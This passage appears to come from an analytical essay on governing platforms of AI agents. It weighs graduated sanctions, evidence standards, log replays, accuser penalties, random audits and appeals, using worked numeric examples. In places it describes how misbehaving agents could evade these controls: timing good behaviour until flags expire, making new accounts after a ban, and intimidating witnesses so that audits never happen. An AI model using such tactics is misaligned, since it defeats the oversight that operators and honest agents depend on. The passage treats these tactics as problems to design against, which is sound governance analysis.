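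Stricter selection made populations settle faster but had little effect on the outcome. In a more complex version, where new beliefs kept appearing, harmful beliefs became significantly rarer without a loss in test performance only when both the tests changed over time and the evaluators improved at recognising true value.

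## Do graduated sanctions protect honest agents?

A platform that can't avoid flagging honest agents by mistake can still limit the harm from each mistake by using graduated sanctions, which start small, perhaps with a warning, and grow if the violations continue. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found them in many communities that had managed a shared resource successfully, and made them one of the design principles in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Under such sanctions, a villager who mistakenly takes water on the wrong day loses little, while one who steals water every week soon faces a heavy penalty.

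A sanction can grow with the seriousness of an offence or with the number of offences. Shimao and Nakamaru's *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (2013) uses housemates who clean all, some or none of the house to illustrate degrees of cooperation. A penalty based on seriousness would be mild for a housemate who missed a bit. But it would not protect the agent that switched off the leaking backup job, because disabling a backup and deleting files looks like serious sabotage. That agent would get a warning first only if the penalty depended on the number of offences.

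Modelling results differ on whether penalties that grow with the seriousness of the offence work better than fixed ones. Iwasa and Lee's *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous* (2013) shows that graduated fines can maximise a group's total payoff if punishing costs nothing, according to *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment* (Couto, Pacheco and Santos, 2020). Shimao and Nakamaru, however, found strict punishment more effective than graduated punishment among people who interact in a network.

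In Couto and colleagues' model, a group risks losing everything unless enough members contribute, and some members also pay for an institution that fines free riders. When the risk of loss was low, groups produced the shared good more than three times as often if both the fine and the cost of the institution grew with the number of free riders. But the institution fines only free riders, so the model can't show whether graduated fines protect honest members.

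### Waiting for the third flag

Suppose a platform mistakenly flags an honest agent in 5% of rounds and flags a violator in 60%, and each flag is independent of the others. Over ten rounds, each agent's chance of removal depends heavily on how many flags the platform requires before removing an agent.

| Flags before removal | Honest agents removed | Violators removed | Average rounds before a violator's removal |
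|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Over 99.9% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 9% | 99.8% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1% | 99% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 95% | 6.7 |

Removing agents only at their third flag spares nearly all the honest ones and still catches nearly all the violators. But if flags never expire, an honest agent collects five on average over 100 rounds, and the three-flag rule removes 88% of honest agents. EscRepVote's growing penalty for rejected reports has the same weakness. If the platform instead clears all records every ten rounds, it removes only 11% of honest agents over 100 rounds. A violator that knows the schedule can exploit this by behaving well after its second flag until the platform clears its record.

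Whether errors are independent from round to round matters even more. Suppose the platform flags the same 5% of honest agents in every round because of their writing style or role. The average error rate is still 5%, but the three-flag rule removes all of these agents, only two rounds later than immediate removal would.

Less extreme cases are nearly as bad. If the platform flags a tenth of honest agents half of the time and never flags the rest, the three-flag rule removes about 9% of honest agents, compared with 10% under immediate removal. Three flags for the same misunderstood behaviour are little better evidence than one, so a reviewer should check whether the flags have a common cause before counting them separately.

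### Leniency between people

People often become more lenient when they know that mistakes happen. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players chose whether to pay a small cost to give the other a larger benefit. After each round, the pair had a 7/8 chance of playing another. In the noisy versions, the computer reversed each choice with a probability the players knew. Players learned when it had reversed their own choice, but not when it had reversed their partner's, so they couldn't tell a betrayal from an accident.

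These are the results when the benefit was four times the cost:

| Chance of a reversed choice | Players who kept cooperating after a partner's first defection | Players who resumed cooperation after punishing | Overall cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 19% | 78% |
| 1/16 | 77% | 47% | 82% |
| 1/8 | 66% | 32% | 59% |

Fudenberg and colleagues call the behaviour in the second column leniency and that in the third forgiveness. Many players explained that they had treated the first defection as an error. Waiting for more flags follows the same logic. At an error rate of 1/8, a player who always means to cooperate defects twice in a row by accident only one time in 64. People cooperated about as much at the lower error rate as they did without errors, but clearly less at the higher rate, so leniency didn't fully make up for the errors.

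Whether leniency is worthwhile depends on how much players can gain from cooperating. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated how many players used each strategy, then simulated what each strategy would earn against that mix at an error rate of 1/8.

| Strategy | Expected payoff, benefit 1.5 times the cost | Expected payoff, benefit 4 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop cooperating for good after one defection | 3.02 | 23.99 |
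| Punish each defection once | 2.40 | 29.01 |
| Punish only after two defections in a row | 1.53 | 29.67 |
| Never punish | −1.25 | 28.13 |
| Never cooperate | 3.73 | 21.04 |

When cooperation was valuable, a player who gave up on a partner after one defection earned 19% less than one who waited for two. When cooperation was worth little, more players defected and leniency lost money. Similarly, a platform gains more from a lenient rule if most of its agents are honest and their work is hard to replace.

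Partners can also exploit lenient players. A player who punishes only after two defections in a row never punishes a partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating. In the simulations with the highest benefit, a strategy that defected in the first round and was lenient afterwards would have earned 0.2% more than the best strategy that people used, though nobody seems to have used it.

The result is fairly well supported for people, and the entry for *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's replication database lists one successful replication. AI agents may not behave the same way. Fudenberg and colleagues attribute the players' leniency mainly to strategy rather than kindness, because generosity in another game did not predict it. An AI agent could in principle follow the same strategy. However, the experiment's players lost money when cooperation broke down, while a platform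 that removes an honest agent may pass most of the loss on to the agent's operator.

### A ladder of sanctions for AI agents

Johnson's *Deliberative Curation* adapts graduated sanctions to AI agents that write a knowledge base together. The sanctions start with warnings, then limit how often an agent can act, then suspend its privileges, and finally ban it. The protocol counts violations within a window of 50 rounds and gives much more weight to coordinated manipulation or abuse of the system than to poor content. An agent that disabled a backup could therefore move quickly to harsher sanctions, even on its first flag.

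A warning has no effect on an agent that can't remember it. Johnson's protocol therefore lets agents and their operators look up an agent's status, and it notifies the operator at the higher levels. Limits on activity also restrict an agent that never checks its status. Notifying the operator after the first flag would be better for an honest agent, because a misunderstanding is still easy to correct at that point.

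The protocol quarantines broken agents instead of punishing them. An agent with a software bug might, for example, submit duplicates or vote at random. During quarantine, its votes count for less and its contributions go to the back of the review queue, but it doesn't move up the ladder of sanctions. If its operator hasn't repaired it by the deadline, the ordinary sanctions apply. If the platform later finds that an agent it punished was broken, it can reclassify the agent and correct the record.

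The protocol distinguishes broken agents from hostile ones by checking whether their errors are random or consistently favour bad content. This test would probably not help the agent with the backup job, which acted deliberately and would do the same thing at the next leak. A reviewer who mistook its repair for sabotage would have no reason to treat such consistent behaviour as a malfunction.

Johnson claims that the chance of a serious sanction on an honest or broken agent stays below some limit, but supports this only with an informal argument. Johnson argues that the 50-round window is wide enough to keep occasional errors from adding up, but a wider window catches more errors if the number of violations needed for a sanction stays the same. With a 5% error rate, 1% of honest agents collect three flags in ten rounds and 46% do so in 50. Johnson also cites reclassification, which shortens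 a mistaken sanction but doesn't prevent it.

Johnson's simulations can't show whether graduated sanctions protect honest agents, because no agent reached even the first level of the ladder. Each simulation ran 100 programmed agents for 500 rounds, with 30 runs for each of two populations. The paper reports false positive rates of 3.3% and 6.8%, but these are the same when sanctions are switched off, so they don't measure wrongful punishment. Johnson acknowledges that the sanctions remain untested, and suggests that the thresholds may have been too lenient or that the reputation system may have dealt with bad agents first.

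### How a ladder affects the next repair

Graduated sanctions could also reduce the chilling effect, because an agent with a clean record risks little by doing something unusual. Suppose an agent loses 20 if it is removed, the three-flag rule applies, and flags never expire. A repair has a 20% chance of drawing a flag, and a real violation 60%. Afterwards the agent does ten rounds of ordinary work, each with the usual 5% risk of a mistaken flag.

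| Flags already on record | Chance of removal in the next ten rounds | Chance after one more flag | Average cost of a repair | Average cost of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 9% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| One | 9% | 40% | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Two | 40% | 100% | 2.4 | 7.2 |

If the repair is worth 2 to the agent, it will make the repair with a clean record or one flag, but not with two. Under immediate removal, every agent is in the position shown in the last row, so none would make the repair. The ladder therefore removes the deterrent for most agents, but not for those with two flags. Agents that make many repairs are the most likely to get two flags, so the remaining deterrent falls mainly on the agents whose help the platform most needs.

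Graduated sanctions weaken deterrence along with the chilling effect on honest agents. For an agent with a clean record, the expected penalty for a violation is only 0.9, compared with 7.2 under immediate removal, and the expected penalty for a repair falls by the same factor of eight. For a first act, graduated sanctions work like a smaller sanction and can't distinguish good acts from bad ones. They distinguish honest agents from violators only over time, because violators collect flags faster.

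Johnson's protocol encourages unusual contributions in another way, by giving a reputation bonus to contributors whose work survives a challenge. Without the bonus, agents might submit only bland material that nobody would dispute. The protocol caps the bonus so that agents can't earn it repeatedly by arranging challenges to each other's work. A similar bonus for confirmed repairs would give agents more reason to make further repairs without reducing the penalties for violations.

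### The cost of waiting

While a platform waits for more flags, bad agents stay active. In the earlier population of 980 honest agents and 20 bad ones, waiting for the third flag spares about 380 honest agents from removal over ten rounds, but gives the bad agents about 66 more rounds of activity in total. If removing an honest agent does 10 units of harm, waiting is worthwhile as long as each extra round of violations does less than about 58 units. If half of the 1,000 agents are bad, as in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, that limit drops to about 1.2 units. Graduated sanctions therefore suit a platform with few bad agents and minor violations much better than one under heavy attack.

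A single act can also do enormous damage, such as publishing every customer's password. A platform can't wait for the third time, but if it immediately removes agents for anything that looks this serious, the backup repair is at risk again. Quarantine is a better first response because it can stop the damage before anyone decides whether the agent is guilty. Similarly, Johnson's protocol can hide urgently reported content from the public at once and restore it if a full review clears it. In the backup example, the platform could suspend the agent's permission to delete files while letting it keep correcting date formats.

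Even a temporary quarantine can discourage repairs, so its length matters. These figures are the working time agents lose if the platform quarantines them completely after every flag.

| Length of quarantine | Time an honest agent loses | Time a violator loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 5% | 38% |
| 5 rounds | 20% | 75% |

A short quarantine does little harm to honest agents but leaves violators active most of the time. A platform would therefore still need to remove agents whose violations it confirms.

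A ladder of sanctions also depends on agents keeping the same identity. Johnson notes that creating a new agent account costs almost nothing, so a violator can return with a clean record after a ban. Under the three-flag rule, each new account gives it another five rounds on average. At first, the protocol gives newcomers little voting weight and no power to review or dispute other agents' work, but Johnson considers this waiting period a weak barrier to a patient attacker. It also delays every honest newcomer, including any agent returning after a mistaken ban.

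Johnson recommends limits on how fast anyone can create accounts and a registration cost for operators. A platform could go further and count flags against the operator instead of the account, but it would have to adjust for the number of agents. An honest operator with 100 agents and a 5% error rate receives five mistaken flags per round on average and has an 88% chance of reaching three in the first round. A limit based on flags per agent would avoid punishing operators just for being large.

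## Do standards of evidence and appeals protect honest agents?

Graduated sanctions reduce the harm that a mistaken punishment does to an honest agent. A platform can also make fewer mistakes by requiring better evidence, discourage false reports by penalising the agents that file them, and correct mistakes on appeal. These safeguards reduce different kinds of self-protection. Better evidence gives honest agents less reason to conform or to avoid unusual repairs, while penalties for false reports mainly reduce preemptive accusations. Appeals make it less risky for agents to do something unusual and log it openly.

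### What an accuser must prove

An accuser should have to show that an act happened, that the accused agent did it, and that the rules did not permit it. In the backup example, the log proves that the agent deleted the files, so only checking whether the rules permitted the deletion can protect the agent.

Stricter standards of proof also let more violators escape. Suppose the platform from the base-rate example can act on a flag alone or also require supporting records. As before, removing an honest agent does 10 units of harm and leaving a bad one in place does 50. The error rates for the two stricter rules are invented.

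| Evidence required | Honest agents removed (of 980) | Bad agents removed (of 20) | Mistaken share of removals | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag alone | 49 | 19 | 72% | 540 |
| Flag and one supporting record | 10 | 16 | 38% | 300 |
| Flag and two supporting records | 1 | 10 | 9% | 510 |

The strictest rule almost eliminates mistaken removals, but it does nearly as much harm as the loosest because half of the bad agents stay. It also weakens deterrence. If a bad agent loses 15 from removal and gains 10 from a violation, only the first two rules deter the violation. The platform can't use Kaplow's remedy of combining a stricter standard of evidence with a harsher sanction, because it has no sanction harsher than removal.

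Idowu and colleagues suggest matching the response to the strength of the evidence, with closer scrutiny after a weak flag, restricted communication after a stronger one and sanctions only when confidence is high. They also recommend that the team tuning agents for performance not control the thresholds for detecting misconduct.

Reid and colleagues warn that people who handle too many approval requests start to trust automated outputs and stop examining cases properly. They recommend adding known failures to the queue to test whether reviewers catch them. A reviewer who condemned every case would pass that test, so a platform that wants to protect honest agents should also add unusual repairs that it knows were justified.

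### Logs, signatures and replays

Idowu and colleagues propose logging every message between agents, every action and every memory read or write. In the backup example, such a log would show that the agent opened the public folder and saw the keys before it touched the backup job.

Reid and colleagues propose that each organisation cryptographically sign the records of its own agents' actions and add them to a shared log that reveals tampering. They point out that a signature proves only that the organisation committed itself to that account, not that the action happened. An operator could sign a false record that its agent had seen the keys. The operator's account is much more convincing if the storage provider's own record shows the agent opening the folder at the same time.

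A reviewer can also rerun an agent, which no court can do with a person. Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying episodes under changed conditions. Suppose a reviewer restores the project to its state before the repair and runs the agent 20 times, and the agent switches off the backup job in 14 of those runs. The reviewer then makes the folder private and runs the agent another 20 times, and it leaves the job alone every time. This strongly suggests that the exposed keys prompted the repair. An agent that wanted to destroy backups would probably have done so in both versions.

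A single replay would be much weaker evidence than forty because, as Reid and colleagues note, a group of agents can start from the same state and produce different outcomes. An agent that makes the repair 70% of the time has a 30% chance of not making it in any one replay, which could make its honest explanation look false. The reviewer may also be unable to restore the other agents, especially if they belong to other companies. And a saboteur that waits for a leak to use as a pretext would pass the test. Forty runs are reasonable before a permanent ban, but probably not before a warning.

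### When nobody can tell which agent is responsible

Reid and colleagues describe three ways that investigators can fail to identify the agent that caused an outcome. The records may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to find in complete records, or there may be no decisive step. Better records can help with the first two problems but not the last.

Suppose one agent makes a folder public so that users can download a new release. Another, following an old instruction, sets the nightly backup to write to that folder. A third adds the access keys to the list of files to back up. Each change is reasonable by itself, but together they leak the keys. If the platform punishes any of these agents, it will punish an honest one. It would do better to change the process instead, for example by blocking backups to public folders.

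Intent is even harder to prove. According to Idowu and colleagues, it is nearly impossible to prove whether a language-model agent meant to coordinate with others or arrived at a profitable pattern by accident. Shared training data and similar architectures can also make independent agents look coordinated. A standard that requires proof of intent might therefore protect nearly everyone, including colluders. A platform could instead order the agents to stop the harmful pattern without finding any of them guilty, and sanction only those that continue.

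Evidence also has to identify which agent acted. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate identifier for each running instance, because many agents may share a model or even a login. If a platform blames the model for what one instance did, it may punish hundreds of other instances that did nothing wrong.

Changes over time are harder to handle. A developer can alter a sanctioned model by 1% and release it under a new name, and Idowu and colleagues say there is no accepted point at which it becomes a different agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares an agent that copies itself and takes new credentials to a "phoenix company", which closes to escape its debts and reopens under another name. Because copying is easy, an honest agent banned by mistake may recover fastest by opening a new account, but this looks exactly like evasion.

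Linking each account to a verified owner would help. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes that agents could be required to hold capital or insurance against the damage they do. If a banned agent lost this money with its account, starting again would be expensive. But an honest agent banned by mistake would lose it too, so the platform should hold the money until any appeal is over.

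### Penalties for accusers

A penalty for false reports discourages agents from accusing another agent first. But an honest witness's report can also be rejected, as happened under Ye and Steinhardt's Backfire mechanism.

Suppose a liar gains 10 by getting a rival removed, while an honest witness gains 2 when a real violator is removed, because most of the benefit goes to others. Both face the same penalty if the verifier rejects their report.

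| False reports that fool the verifier | Penalty needed to deter the liar | How sure an honest witness must be that the verifier will agree |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 56% |
| 50% | 10 | 83% |
| 80% | 40 | 95% |

If the verifier is good, a small penalty for accusers deters liars, and most honest witnesses are still willing to report. A poor verifier requires a penalty so large that only witnesses who are nearly certain will come forward. Penalties for accusers therefore work best as an addition to good verification rather than a substitute for it.

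A platform can lower the risk to witnesses by treating an unproven report differently from an invented one. An agent that reports a colleague for deleting a file, when the file turns out to have been temporary, has made a mistake. If an agent's own log shows that it never looked at the file, it probably made the claim up, and only that agent should be penalized. Requiring every report to cite log entries would make the two cases easier to distinguish and reduce the work of checking. Idowu and colleagues worry that agents will report collusion through vague summaries or probabilities, and that verifying these reports could overwhelm the system.

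Another option is to pay for accurate reports. Idowu and colleagues describe a bounty paid to an agent once an overseer has verified its report. They note that paying informants a share of the fines seems to have brought American financial regulators many more good tips. But if the bounty is too high, reporting may become the most profitable activity on the platform. Idowu and colleagues also suggest dedicated observers that don't compete with the agents they watch. Such an observer gains nothing from eliminating a rival, but if it earns rewards only for finding misconduct, it has a reason to find misconduct where there is none.

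### How a muted response can protect witnesses

An honest witness may also fear the agent it reports. Hiding the witness's name doesn't help if the platform investigates only after a report, because an investigation then reveals that someone reported the agent. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, model this problem with a principal who can intervene, an agent who may misbehave, and a monitor who sees the misconduct but can't prove it. The agent can threaten to punish the monitor if the principal intervenes. It can target these threats more precisely when the principal follows the monitor's reports more closely.

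Suppose a saboteur tells its only witness that it will retaliate after any audit. An audit lowers the saboteur's payoff by 2.5 on average, and retaliating lowers it by another 4. If the platform audits only after reports, the threat silences the witness and no audit takes place, so the saboteur never has to retaliate and loses nothing by making the threat.

Suppose the platform also audits 30% of agents at random. The saboteur has to retaliate after those audits too, or the witness will stop believing the threat.

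| Chance of an audit without a report | Chance of an audit after a report | Saboteur's cost if it threatens and the witness stays silent | Saboteur's cost if it makes no threat and the witness reports | Does the threat pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 30% | 100% | 1.95 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 30% | 70% | 1.95 | 1.75 | No |

Random audits alone aren't enough in this example. The platform also has to ignore some reports, so that the saboteur loses more from the threat than it gains by silencing the witness. As a result, 30% of reports lead to nothing, but if the platform acted on every report, the saboteur would silence the witness and no reports would arrive.

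The random audits fall mostly on honest agents, so they must not interrupt work. If each audit meant a week in quarantine, protecting witnesses would burden every other agent. The platform could avoid interruptions by reading stored logs in the background, but the saboteur wouldn't know about such an audit unless the platform told it, and the argument depends on the saboteur seeing audits that no report caused.

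### Why an appeal can correct mistakes cheaply

An appeal lets the sanctioned agent or its operator have someone else reconsider the decision. Of the 68 agents flagged in the base-rate example, 49 are honest and 19 are bad. Suppose the platform removes all 68, every agent appeals, and 80% of the honest agents and 10% of the bad ones win.

| | Removed at first | Win on appeal | Still removed |
|---|---|---|---|
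| Honest agents | 49 | 39.2 | 9.8 |
| Bad agents | 19 | 1.9 | 17.1 |
| Honest share of those removed | 72% | | 36% |

The appeals prevent 392 units of harm to honest agents and cause 95 units by letting bad agents back in. But more than a third of the remaining removals are still mistaken, because there were so many mistakes before the appeals.

The platform could instead have examined every case more carefully the first time. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) explains why appeals can be the better choice. People who lose a case often know whether the decision was wrong. If the people who appeal are mainly those who were wrongly judged, the second tribunal hears only a fraction of the cases and spends most of its effort on real mistakes.

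Shavell's argument is strongest on platforms where most flags are already correct, because those platforms save the most by leaving careful review to appeals. In the example, if only honest agents appeal, the second reviewer still has to examine 49 of the 68 cases. Reviewing all 68 carefully at the start would take only about 40% more work and would spare the honest agents a wrongful removal. If half of the 1,000 agents were bad, the same detector would flag 475 bad agents and 25 honest ones, so appeals would need 25 careful reviews instead of 500.

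It also depends on who appeals. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, gives the condition in a footnote. Let *R*c be what an appeal is worth to somebody the tribunal judged wrongly, *R*n what it is worth to somebody it judged correctly, and *c* the cost of appealing. Only the wrongly judged appeal if

*R*c > *c* > *R*n

If appealing costs so little that everyone appeals, the tribunal can add a fee *f* so that *R*c > *c* + *f* > *R*n. If it costs so much that nobody appeals, a subsidy can produce the same separation.

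Appeals by AI agents will usually need a fee to deter bad agents, because a language model can write an appeal for almost nothing. Suppose reinstatement is worth 10 and filing costs 0.5. If an appeal is worth 8 to an honest agent and 1 to a bad one, both will file. Adding a fee of 2 stops the bad agents, while honest ones still have a clear reason to appeal.

The same fee can also keep an honest agent from appealing when it has little at stake. If reinstatement is worth only 2 to the agent, an appeal is worth 1.6 on average but costs 2.5. Refunding the fee to agents that win their appeals mostly solves this. An honest agent then loses the fee only one time in five, so its average cost falls to 0.9, while a bad agent still pays 2.3 on average.

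An agent must also know, or be able to find out, that the decision was wrong. An agent without memory can't recall why it deleted a file, so its operator would have to read the log. An operator with thousands of agents might not bother, or might program all of them to appeal automatically, in which case an appeal would no longer indicate that the decision was wrong.

If only wrongly judged people appealed, a judge could let every appellant win, but then the guilty would appeal too. In *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, Edward Schwartz raised the issue of judges drawing inferences from the decision to appeal. Shavell, who had assumed that appeal judges look only at what happened at trial, replied that it would be improper for a judge to cite the appeal itself as a reason for a decision. A language model trained on past appeals might learn to treat the fact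 of an appeal as evidence of error. A platform should therefore test its appeal reviewer on appeals it knows to be unfounded.

The possibility of an appeal can also improve the first decision. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that judges decide more carefully to avoid being overruled, and that this costs little when they can anticipate which decisions would lead to an appeal. The prospect of being overruled won't improve the decisions of a program that checks reports unless its developers use reversals to retrain or replace it. Human reviewers may become less careful if they expect somebody else to catch their mistakes.

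### Why waiting can still chill a repair

Appeals could in principle greatly reduce the chilling effect without weakening deterrence much. In the earlier example, any sanction between 10.3 and 22.2 deterred the harmful act without deterring the unusual beneficial one. If appeals instantly overturned 80% of mistaken sanctions and 10% of correct ones, that range would become 11.2 to 111.

But an agent that stays excluded during its appeal loses work that it doesn't get back if it wins. Suppose it has 30 rounds of work left, each worth 1, and would lose them all if removed. A repair is worth 4 to it and, as before, raises its risk of removal by 18 percentage points. If it wins 80% of appeals, the average value of the work it loses by making the repair depends on how long an appeal takes.

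| Length of the appeal | Average cost of the repair | Does the agent make it? |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal possible | 5.4 | No |
| Immediate | 1.1 | Yes |
| 10 rounds | 2.5 | Yes |
| 20 rounds | 4.0 (just under) | Barely |
| 25 rounds | 4.7 | No |
| 30 rounds | 5.4 | No |

An appeal does not help an agent if the decision comes after the agent has finished its work, however fair that decision is. This is a serious problem for agents that exist for an afternoon, because Reid and colleagues expect disputes between organisations to proceed only at human speed.

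Letting agents keep working until their appeals are over would encourage bad agents to appeal just to gain time. If an appeal took 20 rounds, every appellant would gain 20 rounds of work, win or lose. The value of an appeal would rise from 8 to 28 for an honest agent and from 1 to 21 for a bad one, so the fee of 2 would no longer deter bad agents. A better compromise is the partial quarantine described earlier. It suspends only the power in dispute, so an honest agent would lose little by waiting and a saboteur could do little damage.

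### Notice, reasons and restoration

An agent can't appeal a decision it doesn't know about, or answer an accusation it hasn't seen. A useful notice would go to both the agent and its operator, and would identify the act, the rule and the evidence. It doesn't need to name the reporter, though details of the evidence may reveal their identity.

When language models draft rules, they readily include such protections but leave out the details. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) analyses constitutions that AI agents drafted in 40 sessions. The most common subject was ending an agent, with 86 clauses. Only 18 of these specify who may do it, and 27 require something like due process or a transparent judicial process without naming an adjudicator. Under one of those 27 clauses, an honest agent would have a right to a hearing but no one assigned to hold it.

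Reid and colleagues offer more practical advice for transactions between organisations, recommending that contracts name arbitrators, set standards of evidence and allow time to cancel valuable commitments. They also describe a hypothetical open directory of agent tools in which a tool harvests data and its victims have no forum in which to seek recourse. An honest agent wrongly given a bad rating in such a directory would also have nowhere to appeal.

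*Agoran* (2025) proposes a marketplace where agents negotiate over mobile network resources and a language model judges their messages by comparing each one with a library of toxic language and collusion patterns. The system warns the senders of borderline messages and fines the senders of malicious or hallucinated ones, which temporarily reduces their influence. It also keeps a permanent audit trail. The audit trail and the temporary nature of the penalty help an honest agent, but the system fines hallucinations, which are usually honest mistakes, in the same way as malicious messages.

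*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that other agents limit their dealings with an agent in proportion to a verified breach, then restore its standing once it has remedied the breach. This suits an agent that did something wrong, but an agent punished by mistake has nothing to remedy. If it has to undo its "violation" to regain its standing, it may have to switch the leaking backup job back on. A platform needs a separate process for mistaken findings, in which it withdraws the finding without asking for a remedy.

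Reopening the account isn't enough either. The ban may have lowered the agent's ranking, driven away customers and left a note in its memory that repairs lead to bans. Some of the constitutions in *Can AI agents make law?* give agents a right to return to an earlier state, which would erase the note but also everything useful the agent had learned since. Adding a correction that the repair was justified would be safer. The platform should also send the correction to the operator, who may have copied the original lesson to other agents.

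The coding experiment proposed earlier could test whether appeals make agents less cautious. In that experiment, an agent earns 4 points for a repair but loses the 20 points from ten later tasks if it is removed. At a 25% risk of mistaken removal, its average loss is 5 points, so an agent that only wants points should leave the problem alone. If 80% of appeals succeed immediately, the average loss falls to 1 point and the agent should make the repair. If the appeal takes as long as nine of the ten tasks, the average loss is 4.6 points and the agent should again leave the problem alone. An agent that makes the repair in both appeal conditions may be reassured by the chance to appeal, regardless of the delay. One that refuses in both is probably reacting to the mention of removal.
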